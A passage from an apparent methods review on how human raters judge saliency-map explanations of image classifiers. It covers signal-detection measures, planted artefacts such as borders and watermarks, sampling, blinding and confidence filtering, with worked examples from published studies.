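| Rater | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
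|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Flags reluctantly | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Flags almost everything | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first two raters are equally good at telling the predictions apart, and differ only in how suspicious they must be before calling one problematic. The last two can't tell the predictions apart at all. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024), a study of voices, used $d'$ to identify participants who answered at random or always gave the same response.

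Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make $z$ infinite. A common remedy is to add half an item to the number flagged and one item to the total before calculating each rate. If a rater flags all seven artefact-based items and all seven others, both rates become 7.5 out of 8, and $d'$ is 0, as it should be.

### The black border

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, ran the full design with untrained raters. They further trained two copies of VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures. They added a black border to pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes for one network, and to every picture for the other, so that the border carried no information about the class.

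Every picture in the study was 224 pixels across, including the border, which was 9 pixels wide. The researchers checked each prediction by cropping the border out. This lowered the first network's score for the label by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average, but changed the second network's score by less than 2%.

The raters were 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each worker read instructions on the method and judged 14 items, seven from each network. Workers answered yes or no to whether the black border affected the prediction, then said how confident they were and how clear the explanation seemed.

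Four of the methods produce an ordinary saliency map: Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The fifth was the paper's own, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). It splits the explanation into concepts that the network has learned, and gives each one its own map and example pictures. The $d'$ values below follow from the published rates:

| Method | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
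|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 27.4% | 1.8 | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 0.7 | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 0.1 | 51.7% | 77.0% |

LRP and SHAP came in between, with 56.6% and 58.3% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters who saw Grad-CAM maps had a respectable hit rate, but they also flagged nearly half of the predictions that did not depend on the border. The Integrated Gradients group did no better than chance and was the most confident. Achtibat and colleagues connect this with an earlier experiment on planted captions, which also found that saliency maps can mislead people.

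We can't tell how much the maps contributed to CRP's lead, because the study did not test the parts of CRP's explanations separately. Workers who used CRP saw the four most relevant concepts, each with a map, example pictures and a short verbal label. Software suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. A label that described the border, or something like it, could have given workers the answer.

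Other raters have been too reluctant to flag problems. *Two4Two* (2021) describes a test with computer-generated abstract animals, in which 30 people judged which attributes a network was using. The researchers had planted biases in colour and rotation, which 43% and 47% of participants identified, respectively. Only 10% wrongly chose posture and 17% the background. Averaging each pair gives a $d'$ of about 1.0, higher than for Grad-CAM in the border study, although the hit rate was far lower. The comparison is rough, because these participants saw example pictures instead of saliency maps, and their false alarms were about attributes the network didn't use, rather than about a second network. A follow-up with the same kind of images, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), found that two more elaborate explanation methods did not significantly outperform a simple baseline that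 used only the network's outputs.

### Why maps produce false alarms

False alarms can come from the maps as well as the raters. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that some maps put a lot of weight on the border even for the network that had no reason to use it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how large this effect can be, without human raters. They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first set came to rely on the watermark. The chance that they scored a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% on pictures like those they had trained on to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

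The saliency maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance the maps gave the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. For all five methods tested, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, as some did in the 2018 sanity checks.

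This also matters for the horse and the source tag, because two of the five methods were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, run with the settings used in that case. A map that highlights a watermark is weak evidence that the network relies on it, so the conclusion that the horse classifier relied on the source tag depends on the edited pictures.

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the label, which a two-coloured map would show. Even so, when a map highlights the watermark for both networks, a careful rater who reads it correctly will still raise a false alarm, and training in reading maps would not prevent this.

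### When nobody mentions the artefact

Workers in the border study learned from the question what to look for. An engineer inspecting a new classifier usually has no such hint. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared people who were warned with people who were not.

They paired one of three artefacts with a single label: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They then added the artefact to pictures that the network had assigned to other labels, and counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the artefact's label. A clean network had to stay below 10% for every artefact and every label.

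The 200 participants judged networks that recognise dog breeds. Of these participants, 52 had no familiarity with machine learning and 47 had limited familiarity, so only about half were close to untrained raters. The researchers explicitly told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

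Some saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept that the researcher has specified with examples, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw predictions alone. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told, clean network | Not told, artefact network | Told, clean network | Told, artefact network |
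|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty network conclusively, and only when they had been warned. TCAV can expose an artefact only if somebody thinks to test for it, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown artefacts.

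The medians support saliency maps slightly more than the conclusion does. Among participants who had no warning, those shown SmoothGrad gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and the other network a 4, while those shown no explanation gave both a 4. The maps may therefore have raised some doubt about the faulty network, though not enough for participants to reject it. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because participants who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty network by the same margin. The question was also about deployment, and someone could notice the tag and still think the network good enough to use.

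The researchers also compared the maps numerically, and the results help explain why people struggled. For pictures of dogs with the tag, they measured how closely each SmoothGrad map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty network's maps scored 0.76 and the clean network's 0.73, so the two would have looked much the same to a rater. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where the faulty network's maps scored 0.66 and the clean network's 0.53. When the artefact was a blurred background, even the faulty network's maps were far from the ideal, scoring 0.30 for dogs and 0.20 for hands.

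### Is the evidence in the map at all?

An engineer who doesn't suspect an artefact, such as a tag, may never look at a picture that has one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared maps for pictures without the artefact, and concluded that these would not alert anyone to the fault. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute this, first by questioning the similarity measure used. They invented an ideal saliency method, which always marks what the network relies on, and a useless one that produces pure noise. For pictures without the artefact, the ideal method scored 0.991 on the measure and the useless one 0.996. Because the measure hardly separates the two, scores on it can't show that real methods fail.

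Their alternative replaces the human with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks to rely on it and 100 not to, using simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested how well it could identify which kind of network an explanation came from, using the 30 of each kind it had not seen. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

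For maps made with Integrated Gradients, the score was 72% to 83% on flat shapes, depending on the artefact, and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional ones. It stayed above chance even for pictures that had no artefact and belonged to classes that never came with one, at 59% to 69% on flat shapes and at least 98% on three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person might use. They conclude that explanations often contain information about the fault in a form that people can't perceive.

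The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people notice an unknown artefact, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether a trained program can find traces of one. Unlike any rater, the program had been trained on maps from 140 networks, labelled with the correct answers. Those maps all involved the same artefact used to test it, so the test was hardly one of finding an unknown artefact. The result is a good reason to build software that screens maps, but it gives no reason to expect an untrained person to find the fault by eye.

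### Do people act on a bad map?

Someone may notice that a saliency map looks wrong and still trust the prediction. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 crowd workers who guessed people's ages from photographs of faces. Most groups saw a network's prediction before guessing, and some also saw a map.

The predictions always came from the same good network, but there were three kinds of maps, made with Integrated Gradients. The first showed what that network relied on, mostly the eyes and lines on the face. The second came from a network that Chu and colleagues had trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. The third showed random blobs near the edge of the picture. About 83 people took part in each condition.

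Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the prediction. None of the maps changed trust significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. The workers' average error was 8.4 years with no map, 8.0 with the good maps, 8.5 with the background maps and 8.7 with the random maps. These differences were not significant either.

At the end, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. The good maps averaged 5.37, the background maps 5.05 and the random blobs 4.71. Some people noticed the problem, and one described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others wrote that the maps missed the face but the ages sounded about right, so they went along with them.

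Ignoring a bad map was sensible in one respect, because the predictions were good and these people lost nothing by it. The estimates also don't rule out a moderate effect, since random maps could have moved guesses away from the prediction by up to 1.48 years. The ratings are more worrying for studies of saliency maps. The form combined two questions into one, so a blob may have been rated higher for being easy to read. But if random blobs can get a mean rating above the middle of the scale, such a rating is no evidence that a map is acceptable.

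Information shown alongside an explanation can also sway people. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), researchers gave crowd workers explanations of a biased model with varying amounts of persuasive extras, such as accuracy statistics. The extras increased unjustified support for the model, though the explanations were not saliency maps. In Chu and colleagues' study, hiding the network's accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the faulty maps.

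### From planted artefacts to natural images

Researchers can't count hits or false alarms on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows the network's true reason. Rates measured with planted artefacts apply to these photographs only by analogy, and failures generalise better than successes. If crowd workers with Grad-CAM maps are right only 64% of the time about a black border that the question names, they will probably do no better with a subtle cue that it doesn't name. Workers who did well on the border could still miss the hurdle behind a horse, or see it and think it a reasonable basis for the prediction.

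The planted tests are also easier because researchers remove the doubtful cases. In the border study, raters saw only cases where cropping changed the score by at least 20% or by less than 2%. Natural predictions often depend partly on the object and partly on its surroundings, so there may be no correct yes-or-no answer.

Planted artefacts give a known answer only to questions about the artefact, so answers to a more general question, such as "Is this prediction problematic?", can be scored wrongly. The second network in the border study did not rely on the border, but it might have recognised some objects by their backgrounds. A rater who flagged such a prediction would be right, but the scoring would count a false alarm.

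Raters' flags are also less likely to be right when problematic predictions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 correct predictions are problematic, and that raters have the rates from the worked example, 80% hits and 40% false alarms. They flag 40 of the 50 problematic predictions and 380 of the other 950. Fewer than one in ten of the 420 flagged predictions is problematic, and a researcher who used the flagged share as an estimate of how common the problem is would report 42% instead of 5%. The border study doesn't show this effect because half of its items depended on the border.

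If the two rates were known for natural images, simple arithmetic would recover the true share $p$ from the flagged share $q$:

$$p = \frac{q - F}{H - F} = \frac{0.42 - 0.40}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.05$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. A researcher who assumed a rate of 35% instead of 40% would get an estimate of about 16%, three times too high. Using rates from a study with black borders is therefore risky.

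Researchers can better estimate what the network relied on by editing a sample of the natural pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. They would remove the region that raters objected to, check whether the score for the label falls, and do the same for pictures that the raters accepted. The result would still be an estimate, because the editing itself can change the network's output, but it would come from the same kind of images and the same raters as the judgements it is meant to check.

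## Which images should be shown, and what should raters not be told?

Researchers often use raters to test a metric, a formula that scores how likely each correct prediction is to be problematic. They choose a threshold, flag the predictions that score above it, and check whether the raters agree. The same metric can look excellent or poor depending on which predictions the raters see.

### Random, balanced and extreme samples

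A *random sample* gives every correct prediction the same chance of selection, so researchers can use it to estimate how common predictions that raters would judge problematic are, and what share of them the metric finds. But it takes many ratings to find a few problematic predictions. If one prediction in twenty is problematic, a sample of 100 will contain only about five.

A *balanced sample* contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged predictions. It describes each group well with fewer ratings, but the combined totals no longer represent the classifier's predictions as a whole. Suppose a metric flags 100 of 1,000 correct predictions, and raters see 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They call 25 of the flagged and 5 of the unflagged predictions problematic, so the metric flagged 25 of the 30 problematic predictions in the sample, or 83%. Scaled up to all 1,000 predictions, about 50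 flagged and 90 unflagged ones would be problematic, so the metric flagged only about 50 of 140, or 36%. This estimate depends heavily on a few ratings. If raters had objected to three unflagged predictions instead of five, it would be 48%.

An *extreme-score sample* includes the predictions with the highest and lowest scores and leaves out the middle. It's a quick first test, since a metric that doesn't match people's judgments on the clearest cases is unlikely to be useful. A match is less informative, because it doesn't show where to put the threshold or how well the metric works on ordinary predictions.

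A balanced sample also makes the raters' own verdicts look more reliable than they would be on everyday predictions, where false alarms can outnumber correct objections. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time about problematic predictions and 80% of the time about sound ones, and they judge 1,000 items:

| | Half are problematic | One in twenty is problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic items | 500 | 50 |
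| Problematic items that raters call problematic | 400 | 40 |
| Sound items that raters call problematic | 100 | 190 |
| Share of "problematic" verdicts that are right | 80% | 17% |

The raters are equally skilled in both columns, but 80% of their objections are right only when the set is balanced.

If raters see only the items a metric flags, the study can't reveal the ones it misses. *CrossSwitch* (2026), a study of video generators, avoided this problem by showing two raters 40 randomly chosen pairs of videos and withholding an automatic scorer's verdicts. Each rater accepted at least 96% of the outputs the scorer had passed, so the scorer would have looked nearly perfect if they had seen only those. But for one training method, the scorer passed only 42.5% of the outputs, while the raters accepted 77.5% and 80%.

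A sample can also be balanced across tasks and still consist mostly of failures. Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026), in *Image-Space Rule Discovery*, tested an automatic scorer for edited worksheets on 440 outputs, spread evenly over tasks, types of instruction and models. The scorer agreed with the majority of three raters on 95.5% of them. But the other published figures imply that the raters passed only about 77 outputs, so a scorer that marked every output as a failure would have agreed with them on 82.5%.

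Some studies combine the approaches. In the depth-estimation study *Plausible Is Not Proven*, raters judged up to 40 image regions for each label that a program had assigned, plus 60 drawn at random from the rest, so rare labels appeared often enough to assess. The researchers also used at most three regions per picture so that a few pictures could not dominate the result.

### Raters respond to the mix

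The example with 1,000 items assumes that raters' hit and false-alarm rates stay the same however common targets are, but people often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar effect among radiologists. The researchers added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than they did when they read all 100 scans together.

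Majority voting can make the problem worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which undergraduates sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what share was cancerous, and when it was 10% they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. If three independent raters are each right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

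$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. Here $p$ is 0.489 and the majority's chance is 0.484. In the experiment, too, misses rose as the researchers combined more answers, up to seven per cell.

The effect can also reverse. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity mainly shifts people's threshold for answering "target" and has little effect on how well they can tell targets from the rest ($d'$). People who learn after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift, and others found that people began to count doubtful cases as targets. Nobody can give raters reliable feedback on natural predictions, so raters who seldom see a clear fault may start objecting to small ones.

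Researchers can influence the threshold with practice items that have known answers. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the pictures with feedback, while keeping it at 20% among the unlabelled pictures. This reduced misses. A saliency study could use predictions with planted artefacts as its feedback items, though this would also teach raters to look for artefacts.

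### Scores, names and confidence

Raters who see the metric's score may adjust their answers to match it, so their agreement with the metric would partly reflect deference. The order of items can also reveal the score, for example if all the flagged items come first. Hiding the score has little downside in a test of the metric, but the result won't show how well an engineer who sees the score would use it.

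Hiding the name of the explanation method stops raters from favouring one they know is popular or new. A specialist may still identify the method from the instructions for reading the map, which raters need, or from the map's appearance, since some methods produce crisp outlines and others soft blobs. This is an advantage of using untrained raters, who are unlikely to recognise the method from either.

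Position is another clue. For *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turned comparison figures from computer vision papers into multiple-choice questions. They noted that authors often put their own method in the last column, so they shuffled the options and gave each rater in their human study a different order. Using a different order for each rater also keeps tiredness or growing strictness from always affecting the same items. For each participant, *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) randomized both the order of the artworks and the order of the seven saliency maps for each artwork.

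A rater who knows that a map comes from the improved model may expect to see an improvement. Hiding the model's identity prevents this, with the minor drawback that raters can't learn how a particular model tends to behave. The case for hiding the model's confidence is less clear. A rater might take 99% confidence as a sign of sound reasoning, but a prediction based on a watermark is also more worrying when the model's confidence is high. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, some participants saw the classifier's scores and others didn't, and this made no difference to how often they mentioned the kinds of features a map can highlight. However, this result only covers what participants noticed, and seeing the scores might still have led them to approve of more predictions.

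Researchers can collect judgments made with and without a piece of information by asking raters twice. Raters in the VisionQ study first chose between outputs without a reference image. The software locked their answer, then showed the reference and asked again. Agreement with the answer key rose from 58.2% to 64.6% for one rater and from 43.0% to 55.7% for the other, although seeing the outputs a second time may also have helped. The same procedure would work for showing raters a model's confidence.

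### HIVE and the hidden labels

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of hiding labels, with 19 studies of 50 crowd workers each, 950 in all. It compared four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. BagNet scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the results. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches from training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges the matches as a series of yes-or-no decisions.

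In the *agreement task*, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that it was correct or incorrect. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, each person judged five correct and five wrong predictions in random order. Kim and colleagues hid the predicted and true labels, and used pictures of bird species and ImageNet photographs. They also removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores and shuffled its matches, which normally run from most to least similar, because participants had to rate the similarity themselves.

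| Explanation | Pictures | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed most wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. If rejecting a wrong prediction counts as a hit, the rates for Grad-CAM on birds give a $d'$ of about 0.15, which means participants could barely tell wrong predictions from correct ones. In another version that also showed three example pictures of the predicted class, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher for Grad-CAM and 7.1 higher for BagNet, but participants still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

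Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when they are wrong. The study does not show how much of the trust came from the explanations, because people may simply tend to answer "correct" and no group judged the predictions without explanations. With the labels hidden, such a group would have had no basis for its judgments.

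In the *distinction task*, participants saw four explanations for the same picture, each for a different label, and had to find the one for the correct label. Comparing explanations makes it harder to accept one uncritically. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

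Hiding the labels was necessary in this task because anyone who recognised a cat could have picked the explanation labelled "cat" without looking at the map. When Kim and colleagues showed the true label for ImageNet images, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell slightly, to 49.2% and 27.2%. They suggest that people who saw the label favoured maps that covered the named object. But each version had 50 participants, who varied widely, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

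In a study of problematic correct predictions, raters need to see the predicted label, because whether a feature is core or spurious depends on it. Researchers can still avoid telling raters that every prediction is correct. Raters who know this may excuse a bad saliency map because the model got the answer right, while those who don't may spend effort checking the label and may object to a prediction because they think the label is wrong. Asking separately whether the label is right would identify those objections.

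### People expect the classifier to see what they see

Some of the trust that participants showed in the HIVE studies may have existed before they saw any explanation. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 crowd workers to guess which of two labels a classifier had given to a picture (*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*). *Belief projection* is the tendency to assume that the classifier will answer as you would. Someone who recognised every object and always made this assumption would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its mistakes.

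People who saw no explanation came fairly close to this, predicting 85% of the correct answers but only 33% of the mistakes. The gap was wider for familiar categories, where people were surer of the answer themselves. A full explanation of saliency maps and carefully chosen example pictures raised the share of mistakes people predicted to 44%, but lowered the share of correct answers they predicted to 79%. Saliency maps made people more willing to expect a mistake, whether or not the classifier had made one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that maps generally increase trust, though the task was different from those in HIVE.

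Whether the full explanation helped overall depends on the mix of correct and wrong predictions shown. Yang and colleagues deliberately included 100 wrong predictions and only 50 correct ones, and people's overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0% with the explanation. If their accuracy on each type of prediction stayed the same, the explanation would help only when fewer than about 64% of the classifier's predictions were correct. For a classifier that is right three times out of four, the explanation would lower people's accuracy from about 72% to 70%.

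Belief projection probably also affects judgements about reasons, although this experiment measured only predictions of labels. A person who recognises a horse by its head may assume that the classifier did too, and accept any blob that touches the head. Some study designs make the rater's own view the explicit standard. In the art history study, participants marked the regions they considered relevant, then ranked the maps by how well each matched those regions, so the ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

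### Hiding the hypothesis without hiding the question

Raters who know what the researchers hope to find may try to help. *PreviewDiff* (2026), a study of image and video generation, therefore did not make its goals clear to its nine raters. But raters without a clear purpose may invent one. Vu and colleagues avoided this by hiding the method names and the source papers' claims while telling raters to judge the images by the stated criterion, not by overall attractiveness.

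Researchers can hide their hypothesis from raters, for example that the retrained model will do better, without changing the task. Whether to hide the existence of an artefact is a separate decision, because raters who hear that some models may rely on a text tag know what to look for. The experiment by Adebayo's group on unknown artefacts showed that a warning can change the result. Researchers should withhold it if they want to know whether people discover an artefact, and give it if they want to know whether people can recognise one.

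### Other raters' answers and "cannot tell"

People who see each other's answers tend to converge, so their agreement no longer shows that each of them saw the same thing. Vu and colleagues told raters not to discuss the questions before submitting. But when raters can't discuss the questions, they can't correct each other's misunderstandings of the instructions. Sugiyama and colleagues dealt with this by giving everyone a codebook that defined each judgement and explained how to handle ambiguous cases. They hid the models' identities, the experimental conditions, the automatic scores and the other raters' judgements from each rater, and calculated agreement before resolving any differences.

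Which rater scores higher can depend on how researchers count "cannot tell" answers. The two VisionQ raters answered 126 questions each. The first chose "cannot tell" once, and the second chose it 38 times. If "cannot tell" counts as not matching the answer key, the first rater scored higher, with 57.9% against 47.6%. If those answers are excluded, the second scored higher, with 68.2% against 58.4%. On the 88 questions where neither chose "cannot tell", the first rater scored 62.5% and the second 68.2%.

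The VisionQ option also covered ties, whereas *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), a study of software that turns text into three-dimensional scenes, offered its 20 participants "tie" and "uncertain" as separate options. When the two pictures differed only in camera settings, 41.6% of the answers were "tie" and 10.2% were "uncertain". Frequent ties are a finding, and a forced choice would have made about half of these answers close to random. PreviewDiff nevertheless did not allow ties, because raters would have chosen them too often.

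Researchers should also decide which items to include before they see the answers. The VisionQ analysis leaves out 24 further questions that failed a check of their answer options, and on these the raters chose the keyed answer only 29% and 4% of the time. Including them would have lowered the overall figures from 57.9% and 47.6% to about 53% and 41%. The exclusions may well be sound, but readers can be sure of that only if the rule was set before the answers were seen. Before collecting any judgements for Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners, the researchers recorded their selection rules and how they would interpret the results.

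### When the authors are the raters

Small studies often use their own authors as raters, and hiding the scores and names does not blind them. They may remember particular pictures from months of development, recognise a method by the look of its maps, and know roughly what share of the items the metric flagged. They also know the hypothesis and which answers would help the paper.

How much it matters what raters know about the study depends on the result. Three of the five raters in *Plausible Is Not Proven* were authors, and their consensus agreed with their own program's labels barely more often than chance. This low agreement is believable because bias would probably have raised it. The two outside raters, who joined after a first analysis, posed a different problem because they spent only about four seconds on each region.

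One of Sugiyama's three raters was also an author, but every pair of raters agreed on at least 96% of the strict verdicts, so the author's answers can't have been very different from the others'. However, judging whether a saliency map looks reasonable leaves much more room for opinion than marking worksheets with a codebook. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a study of language models, used a safer arrangement. Two people from outside the project scored all 180 responses, and an author, who could not see the model, the condition or the automated score, settled only the 17 on which they differed widely.

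## What happens when low-confidence answers are discarded?

Independent raters with clear instructions still guess sometimes. Researchers often ask them how sure they are of each answer, and some then throw out the unsure answers. This procedure, *confidence filtering*, has four steps:

1. A rater answers the question about an item and rates their own confidence, for example from 1 ("guessing") to 5 ("certain").
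2. The researcher fixes a threshold, such as 4.
3. The researcher drops every answer with a confidence rating below the threshold.
4. The researcher combines the remaining answers into one verdict per item, by majority or another rule.

Two figures describe the result. For a threshold $t$, *coverage* is the share of answers that remain, and the accuracy among retained answers is the share of those that are right:

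$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{answers with confidence} \ge t}{\text{all answers}} \qquad \text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{\text{right answers with confidence} \ge t}{\text{answers with confidence} \ge t}$$

A higher confidence threshold lowers coverage, and researchers hope that it raises accuracy. They can check whether accuracy rises only when they know the right answers, as they do with planted artefacts. With ordinary photographs, they can check only whether the retained answers agree more often.

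No published study appears to have asked raters directly whether a correct prediction is "problematic" and then discarded the low-confidence answers. Singla and Feizi's workers rated their confidence about core and spurious features, but these ratings did not affect the vote. The best available guides are simple arithmetic and studies of similar judgements.

### A gain that comes from easier items

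Suppose raters give 100 answers about predictions whose basis the researcher knows. Sixty concern clear items, such as a map that plainly marks a source tag, and 90% of these answers are right. Forty concern ambiguous items, such as a blob that covers half a horse and half a hurdle, and 50% of these are right. A threshold then removes 10 answers of the first kind and 30 of the second:

| | Answers before | Right | Answers after | Right |
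|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 60 | 54 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Ambiguous items | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| All items | 100 | 74 (74%) | 60 | 50 (83%) |

Discarding the least confident 40% of answers raises accuracy from 74% to 83%, but only because raters were more confident about the clear items, whose share of the answers grew from 60% to 83%. Raters were right 90% of the time on clear items and 50% of the time on the others, and within each group their confident answers were no more likely to be right than their unsure ones. With the original mix of items, the retained answers would be right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the time, as before.

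The 83% is useful to someone who wants a set of dependable labels and doesn't mind which items they come from. But it is a misleading measure of how well people judge the classifier's predictions, because it leaves out most of the hard ones.

Filtering can shift a study's main result in the same way. Suppose raters give 60 answers about clear predictions and 40 about ambiguous ones, and filtering leaves 50 and 10. If they call 10% of the clear predictions and half of the ambiguous ones problematic, both before and after filtering, the reported share of problematic predictions falls from 26% (26 of 100) to 17% (10 of 60), although no rater has changed an answer.

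A fall like this could also be a correction, which is the best case for filtering. Suppose raters thought about 80 of the 100 answers and flagged 10% of those predictions, while the other 20 answers are coin flips by raters who had stopped paying attention. Together they produce 18 flags. If the inattentive raters report low confidence, filtering removes their answers and the flagged share falls from 18% to 10%. If the attentive raters are right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 82% to 90%. Few items drop out if the guesses are spread evenly across items.

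A researcher can tell the two cases apart by comparing sure and unsure answers to the same items. In the first example, sure and unsure answers are equally accurate on each kind of item. In the second, sure answers are right 90% of the time and unsure ones 50%.

Raters may report low confidence because they can't tell what the highlighted region covers, or because they can see that it covers a hurdle but aren't sure whether that makes the prediction problematic. Discarding their answers removes noise in the first situation but hides that the case is debatable in the second. A single confidence rating doesn't distinguish the two kinds of doubt, so a form would need to ask about them separately.

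### Are people surer when they read a map correctly?

Discarding low-confidence answers improves the verdicts on a given item only if people tend to be more confident when they are right. There is little evidence that they are when they judge from saliency maps. The most direct test is the planted-caption experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV. The networks in that experiment relied much more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each did six tasks, covering three object classes and two saliency methods, and judged from the maps whether the picture or the caption had mattered more.

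Workers who saw the maps answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They marked similar shares of their right and wrong answers "very confident", so keeping only those answers would have left accuracy about the same.

Whenever one saliency method led workers to the right answer, the other led them to the wrong one. The 52% may therefore reflect an average across maps that pointed clearly to the picture and maps that pointed just as clearly to the caption, rather than guessing. If so, the workers had no reason to feel less sure when they were wrong.

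Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern with a harder question. They showed 60 engineering students ten pictures each, along with two partly covered versions of each picture. The students chose the version they thought the network would score higher for the original label, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another saw maps from I-GOS, and a third saw structured attention graphs, the paper's own method. Such a graph starts with small regions that on their own produce at least 90% of the network's original score, and shows how the score changes as patches are removed.

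Students with Grad-CAM averaged 5.3 right answers out of 10, and those with I-GOS averaged 5.4. Both groups were about as confident when wrong as when right. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 and were more confident when right than when wrong. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore have raised accuracy in the graph group, which was already the most accurate, and changed it little in the other two.

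The graphs had an advantage because they show the network's scores for partly hidden pictures, which is close to what the students were asked. If the three groups were equal in size, the students who used the graphs gave fewer than 30 wrong answers, so the estimate of their confidence when wrong is rough. But another 40 students, who used simplified versions of the graphs, were also more confident when right, although they scored lower. Whether confidence indicates accuracy seems to depend on the explanation as well as the person.

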